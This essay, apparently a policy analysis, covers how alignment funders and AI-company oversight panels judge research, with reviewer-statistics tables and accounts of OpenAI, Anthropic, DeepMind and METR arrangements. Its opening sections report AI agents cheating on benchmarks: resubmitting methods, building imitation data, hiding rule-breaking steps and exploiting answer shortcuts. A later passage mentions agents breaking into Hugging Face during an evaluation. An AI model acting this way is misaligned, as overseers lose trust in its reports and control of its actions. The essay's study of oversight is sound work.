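Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 attempts by the agents and excluded the 2.4% (about 38) in which they found cheating. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark or hid a step that broke the rules. Human teams face similar temptations when their next payment depends on a score, so a panel should ask how many times a team ran an experiment before reporting the best result.

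An earlier experiment shows how a very good score can shrink outside the original test. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's imperfect answers, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weaker one, and 1 meant it did as well as if trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine AI agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

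The agents also found shortcuts. On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could score well without solving the supervision problem. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' better methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they didn't draw out enough of the larger model's knowledge, and they tried only one way of doing so. Even so, a panel that had judged the method by its original score alone would have been far too confident in it.

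Anthropic staff worked on both studies, and the agents run on its models, so the company benefits if such agents look capable. The researchers reported the cheating and the failed transfer, which makes the studies more credible, and they released their code for others to check.

A benchmark can also measure the wrong thing without anyone cheating. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with models' general capability. For example, a test of truthfulness may largely measure how many facts a model knows. A more capable model will then score better even if it is no more honest.

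Suppose a team raises a truthfulness score from 60% to 80%, but also switches to a larger model during the project. If the larger model scores 77% without the team's method, the method contributed only three of the 20 points. The panel can check this by asking for the larger model's score with and without the method. Chen and colleagues compared the same model before and after their training, so a switch to a more capable model can't explain their results.

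A programme that rewards measurable progress may also end up funding only questions where progress is easy to measure. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks partly because other problems, such as finding information a model has learned but leaves out of its answers, lack them. Those problems may matter more as AI systems become harder for people to check. A panel could set aside part of its budget for such work and judge it by written argument, though its reviewers will disagree more.

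### Whether to continue an agenda

Suppose a programme has 80 research agendas and 20% are sound, in the sense that more money for them would produce useful alignment research. A reviewer approves 75% of the sound agendas and rejects 75% of the unsound ones.

| Agendas | Sound | Unsound | Share that are sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 16 | 64 | 20% |
| Approved by one reviewer | 12 | 16 | 43% |
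| Approved by two independent reviewers | 9 | 4 | 69% |

After one favourable review, an agenda is still more likely to be unsound than sound. The reviewer makes mistakes on only a quarter of the unsound agendas, but there are so many of them that the mistakes outnumber the correct approvals. In general, if p is the chance that an agenda is sound before the review and a is the reviewer's accuracy, a favourable review raises the chance to

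pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)).

If the second reviewer disagrees with the first, the two verdicts cancel out and the chance returns to 20%.

The panel's decision also depends on the cost of continuing and the value of the results. Suppose continuing an agenda would cost £400,000, and the panel thinks the results would be worth £800,000 if the agenda is sound and nothing if it isn't. The panel should continue only if the chance that the agenda is sound is above 50%, so one favourable review is not enough but two are. After one favourable review, ordering a second is worth about £71,000 more on average than stopping at once, because there is a 46% chance that the second will also be favourable and justify continuing. A careful review would cost much less than £71,000.

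If a sound agenda were worth £10 million, the panel should continue funding the research even after one unfavourable review, when the chance that the agenda is sound is about 8%. Open Philanthropy reasoned similarly when it funded MIRI for a small chance of very valuable results. But an enthusiast can justify funding almost anything by assigning a large enough value to a sound agenda, so the panel should agree on that value before it sees the reviews.

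An accuracy of 75% may be optimistic. In *TASTE*, safety researchers working separately agreed only 53% of the time when choosing between two short proposals. Two independent reviewers making yes-or-no judgements would agree that often if each was right about 62% of the time. At that accuracy, one favourable review raises the chance that the research has made progress from 20% to 29%, and a second raises it to 40%. The comparison is rough because judging a year of results is a different task from choosing between proposals.

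### Reviewers who are not independent

The 69% also depends on the reviewers making their mistakes independently. Their mistakes would not be independent if the second reviewer saw the first verdict and sometimes repeated it instead of judging the agenda independently.

| How often the second reviewer repeats the first | Chance the agenda is sound after two approvals |
| --- | --- |
| Never | 69% |
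| A quarter of the time | 58% |
| Half the time | 51% |
| Always | 43% |

If the second reviewer always repeats the first, the programme pays for a second review that adds no information. Adding eight more reviewers who do the same would leave the chance at 43%.

Reviewers can make the same mistakes without speaking to each other. Open Philanthropy's four advisers had recently written a paper together, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which proposed practical research on machine learning systems. This may have made all four less interested in MIRI's very different approach, so their scepticism was probably weaker evidence than the scepticism of four unconnected people. They did not all think alike, however, as Christiano was more optimistic than the others. The outside professors were more independent of this group, but they knew less about alignment.

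A programme can also mislead itself by looking for one reviewer who supports an agenda. With five independent reviewers who are each right 75% of the time, an unsound agenda has a 76% chance of winning over at least one of them. If the panel hears only that at least one reviewer approved, the chance that the agenda is sound rises from 20% to just 25%. Open Philanthropy was open about its sceptics when it cited the favourable review in 2017, and that review covered a result that no outsider had assessed in 2016. But anyone who had heard only about the enthusiastic reviewer would have been far too confident in the agenda.

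A different problem, suggested by Soares's predictions, is that some reviewers would be unimpressed by almost anything. Suppose reviewers with little background in a theory praise 20% of sound agendas and 10% of unsound ones. If an agenda has a 20% chance of being sound before review, an unfavourable review lowers that chance only to 18%, while a favourable one raises it to 33%. A panel that knows its reviewers are this hard to please should give little weight to their criticism and much more to their praise.

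The programme can make its reviewers more independent with little effort. It should choose both reviewers before either reports, pick them from different employers and schools of thought, and not show the second reviewer the first one's verdict. It can also give them different work, for example by having one rerun the experiments while the other writes the best case against continuing. The panel should see every review the programme ordered, including any that arrived late or that the staff thought were poor.

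## Panels attached to AI companies

An AI company can show its advisers models and experiments that nobody outside the company has seen, but it usually decides which ones they see and what they may say in public. Anyone joining a company's panel, or deciding how far to trust one, should find out who appoints the members, what they may see and stop, and whether they have any say over the company's alignment research.

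The last question is easy to forget because companies mostly describe their panels' role in releasing products. Suppose a company moves half of its alignment researchers to a new coding product. The next model passes its safety tests, so a panel that can only block releases has no reason to act. The damage may appear two years later, when a more capable model starts to hide its mistakes and nobody at the company has worked out how to detect them.

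The table covers the standing bodies at three companies, based on the companies' public descriptions.

| Body | Who appoints members | What members may see | What they may stop | Say over alignment research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board of the OpenAI Foundation | Safety and security information from across OpenAI | The release of a model | None stated |
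| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | Notice of some major decisions | Nothing directly, but it can replace some directors | None stated |
| Google DeepMind's two safety councils | The company | Internal research and products | Safety plans for high-risk models | They review research projects |

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. According to OpenAI (2024), the committee could at first only make recommendations to the full board. The four directors who led it included Sam Altman, who was therefore helping to check the company he ran as chief executive.

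Sam Altman left OpenAI's safety committee in September 2024, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*. Zico Kolter, who had joined the company's board of directors in August, became the committee's chair. OpenAI had recruited him partly for his research on testing how robust AI models are, so he could question the company's test results himself.

The committee also gained more power when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. It has since belonged to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, OpenAI Group PBC. Under commitments OpenAI made to California's attorney general that month, the committee can require safety measures and halt a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

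This power is much stronger than any the Alignment Project's advisers have. But the Foundation owns a large stake in the company, and its directors have to put safety first even though a long delay to a profitable model could reduce the charity's wealth.

A power over releases also does not cover much of what can go wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Halting a release could not have prevented this accident, because it happened during testing. The OpenAI Foundation describes the committee's role more broadly, as governing safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, but does not say whether the committee can halt an evaluation, a training run or the company's internal use of a model.

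OpenAI's public documents also don't give the committee a say over alignment research. In 2023 the company promised a new "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. It disbanded the team in May 2024, the same month it formed the committee. If OpenAI did something similar today, the committee could object, but its power to halt a release would be poorly suited to restoring a research team.

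Outsiders can't tell how often the committee has used its powers. In late 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever halted a release or required changes, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee could publish how many releases it reviewed and how many it delayed each year without revealing anything useful to a competitor. Zero delays in 20 reviews could mean that the committee was weak or that staff had fixed problems before it met, so it would be a good reason to ask for an example of such a fix.

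### Kolter and Christiano's other roles

Kolter also advises the Alignment Project, which OpenAI has helped fund. The two roles complement each other in some ways, because someone who knows which safety problems a leading company is struggling with can steer public money toward them.

Confidentiality limits what Kolter can tell AISI. Suppose he learns in confidence that OpenAI spent a year on a method for monitoring models and that it failed. AISI then asks its advisers to comment on a draft agenda that recommends the same method. He can't explain why it is a bad idea without breaking OpenAI's confidence, and even withdrawing from the discussion would be a hint. If he keeps quiet, AISI may fund six projects that are likely to fail.

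Recusal doesn't solve this, because AISI needs the information more than it needs Kolter to step aside. A better solution would be for OpenAI to let its directors tell public funders, in general terms, which approaches it has tried without success. The company would lose a little of its lead over competitors but get more useful research from the fund it supports.

Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. According to OpenAI's non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, he is a director of the Foundation but only a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios reported that he was joining both boards.

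Christiano was also a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. The Foundation promised that in that role he would recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The second recusal goes further than it had to, and it stops him from helping to test a competitor's model, where an unfavorable result could benefit OpenAI. But evaluating models was a large part of his government work, so the center loses much of his help.

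The promise in the announcement covers only what Christiano will avoid in his government job, not his work for OpenAI's committee. If the committee discussed how to prepare for a government test, he might know from that job how such tests work. He could easily avoid the discussion, and may have agreed privately to do so.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and stressed that these were subjective beliefs. He also wrote that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

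By that standard, appointing Christiano is not itself evidence that OpenAI is safe, but it makes the committee more likely to notice a weak argument about alignment. If he later resigned in protest, people would probably pay attention, which gives him some influence beyond his vote.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave a trust run by outsiders power over who sits on its board. As the company described it in 2023, the trust has five trustees, who own no shares in Anthropic. The company chose the first five, and the trustees elect their successors. They can choose and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and that number grows over time to a majority.

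Anthropic's trustees choose their successors and don't depend on management for reappointment, which makes the trust more independent than a panel that the chief executive renews each year. But five trustees who share a blind spot will probably elect a sixth who shares it too. The trust's independence is also limited, because Anthropic's rules let a large enough majority of shareholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

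The trust is badly suited to stopping a particular release. If the trustees learned that Anthropic planned to release a dangerous model within days, they could call the directors, but finding and appointing better ones would take months. Their power works more slowly, by giving directors who know they can be replaced a reason to take the trust's concerns seriously. Their influence over alignment research is also indirect. They could appoint a director who cares about it, but the 2023 description includes no power to set the research agenda.

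The trust has at least one power that would let it learn more about the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 report on the risks from its models, but had not. It may have seen no need because other reviewers were already at work. Mowshowitz thinks the trust should use this power next time "at minimum".

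Christiano was one of the first five trustees and left in April 2024 to work for the US government. He has helped oversee two competing companies and advised the government that tests their models.

### Google DeepMind's safety councils

Google DeepMind's two councils consist of its own people. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, a post from April 2025, the company described a Responsibility and Safety Council co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim, its chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led its work on responsibility. It also described an AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg, a co-founder. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

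Legg's council studies the risks of such systems and recommends safety measures. Together, the two councils check research, projects and collaborations against Google's principles for AI. Under the company's 2025 rules for dangerous abilities, they are also among the bodies that may have to approve a safety plan when a model reaches a warning level, for example in its ability to help people carry out cyberattacks.

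These councils probably have more influence over alignment research than OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust. Legg can talk to the researchers every day and may hear about a promising experiment before anyone has written it up. If he thinks the company should study deception, he doesn't need to persuade a board of outsiders first.

A council of employees can't provide an independent check. A member who wants to delay a flagship product may have to argue with the person who sets their pay, and outsiders would not normally hear about the dispute. The company could keep its councils and add two outside scientists with access to the same documents. This would create a risk of leaks, and the scientists could not discuss most of what they read.

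### The DeepMind Health reviewers

Ten years earlier, in July 2016, DeepMind had appointed a panel of nine unpaid outsiders, called Independent Reviewers, to examine its medical division, DeepMind Health. Julian Huppert, a former MP, chaired the panel, which included doctors and technology experts.

DeepMind's health division was developing Streams, an app that warned hospital staff when a patient might have a serious kidney problem. The Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, had given DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner ruled that the hospitals had broken data protection law by sharing them.

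The reviewers had access to the division's staff and systems, and a budget to hire their own experts. They commissioned a security test of its technology, which found only minor weaknesses. In their first annual report, published days after the ruling, they also criticised DeepMind for not involving patients and the public early enough. In their second report, in June 2018, they pressed the company to be clearer about its business model and its relationship with Google, which had owned it since 2014.

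In November 2018, DeepMind announced that the team behind its Streams app would move to Google, and said that a review panel designed for a British organisation was unlikely to suit a global one. The reviewers' work ended when the public had more reason than before to want an independent view of what would happen to the app and its data.

The reviewers' experience shows that a company panel can do useful work if it has money, access and the freedom to publish. But DeepMind could have kept all its promises to them without giving them any power over the most important decision about the division. A panel's terms should cover what happens if the company reorganises or sells the work under review. For instance, the panel could continue for six months after any transfer and publish a final report on the new arrangements.

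### Google's nine-day council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Its eight outside members were to meet four times that year to discuss questions about AI, such as the use of facial recognition. They included a computer scientist, a philosopher and a former US diplomat.

More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, from the council because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Some people also questioned the choice of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google cancelled the council on 4 April, before it had met.

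Google may have wanted a council whose members disagreed. That was a reasonable aim, because a council that staff on one political side found entirely comfortable might have done little to win the other side's trust. The council's critics also had a fair point, because transgender people could be among those most affected by facial recognition and nobody had asked them about the membership.

The episode is good evidence that a company should test support for a panel's membership before announcing it, though it is almost no evidence of how the council would have advised Google. Google could have shown a list of 12 possible members to a few dozen employees and people from affected groups, without letting them veto anyone. It would then have known what objections to expect and, if it still wanted James, could have explained why on the first day.

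Google's announcement also included no procedure for challenging a member's appointment, so the company could only ignore its staff, dismiss one person under pressure or end the whole project. A complaint procedure with a one-month deadline would have given it time to think, although no procedure can stop a company from closing a panel it doesn't want to keep.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

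A company can also invite outsiders to answer one question. From mid-August to late October 2026, researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for alignment because faster progress leaves less time to solve safety problems before more capable models arrive.

METR saw far more than a member of the public could. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it had access to test scores for unreleased models, records of training methods and computing power, staff surveys, and internal documents on research done by AI. METR also interviewed about 15 employees, though the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted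 access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain it.

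One part of the evidence was an index that combines scores on many tests, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica notes that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 with the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The estimate also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, and many questions in alignment research lack them.

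METR's access affected its conclusions. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could have argued that ability had jumped once, with no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models made that much harder to believe. METR also looked for bottlenecks that might slow progress over the next 12 months and found no strong evidence of any. Its view changed several times as it received more detailed information, so a reviewer who stopped halfway might have reached a different conclusion.

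### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing parts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still share its main conclusions about risk.

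Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

This is a serious argument because, if the report had included a training method that made research 30% faster, publishing that method could have sped up every competitor. But redaction also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders who can't see the missing pages can't tell how much was removed for safety and how much for business.

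METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even someone who trusts METR's honesty has to rely on its judgement. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that outsiders may have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but should be able to examine the evidence and reach their own view. Otherwise they can't tell a good evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company. METR's November report falls well short of that standard, as its researchers made clear by describing what they had to leave out.

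### The August risk report

Outside access also allowed METR to compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, the company acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version. It gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

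METR calculated from one of the company's own indicators that the figure was 1.97, just below two. The public sentence was consistent with that, but a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

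In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the researchers agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-driven research.

METR had also criticised an earlier report, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In its review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR reached the same conclusion partly because it had other evidence, including its own tests. A panel that only voted on whether the model was safe would have missed the problem with Anthropic's argument.

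### Choosing the reviewer

METR is better placed than most evaluators to criticise an AI company because it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments. But companies give it free access to their models, and losing that access would make its work much harder, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them. Anthropic gave it more access after the critical review in May, which suggests that one bad review doesn't end the relationship.

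The company still chose the reviewer. Suppose three honest evaluators would estimate the acceleration at 1.4, 1.9 and 2.6, all within the range that Lorica describes. A company that knew their usual methods could pick the one likely to give the figure it preferred, without asking any of them to alter their findings.

Anthropic has since agreed to stronger terms in a separate arrangement with METR. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR would get access similar to an employee's, and that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. Six METR staff have company computers and office space, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted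 material. METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. CNA also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

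A standing panel and an outside reviewer could make up for each other's weaknesses. OpenAI's committee can halt a release but publishes little about its work, while METR can publish its conclusions but has no such power. Anthropic's trust could choose the evaluator for the next risk report, read the full version and question the directors about it. Management would no longer pick its own reviewer, and people with power over the board would see evidence that the public could not.

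The trustees would need a technical adviser to help them read 100 pages on training methods, and Anthropic might resist giving them everything. They could start with a narrower question that bears directly on alignment, such as what share of the company's computing power goes to safety research and whether it is rising. An evaluator could probably answer that in two weeks. Even if Anthropic redacted the amounts, it could let the trustees publish whether the share had gone up or down.
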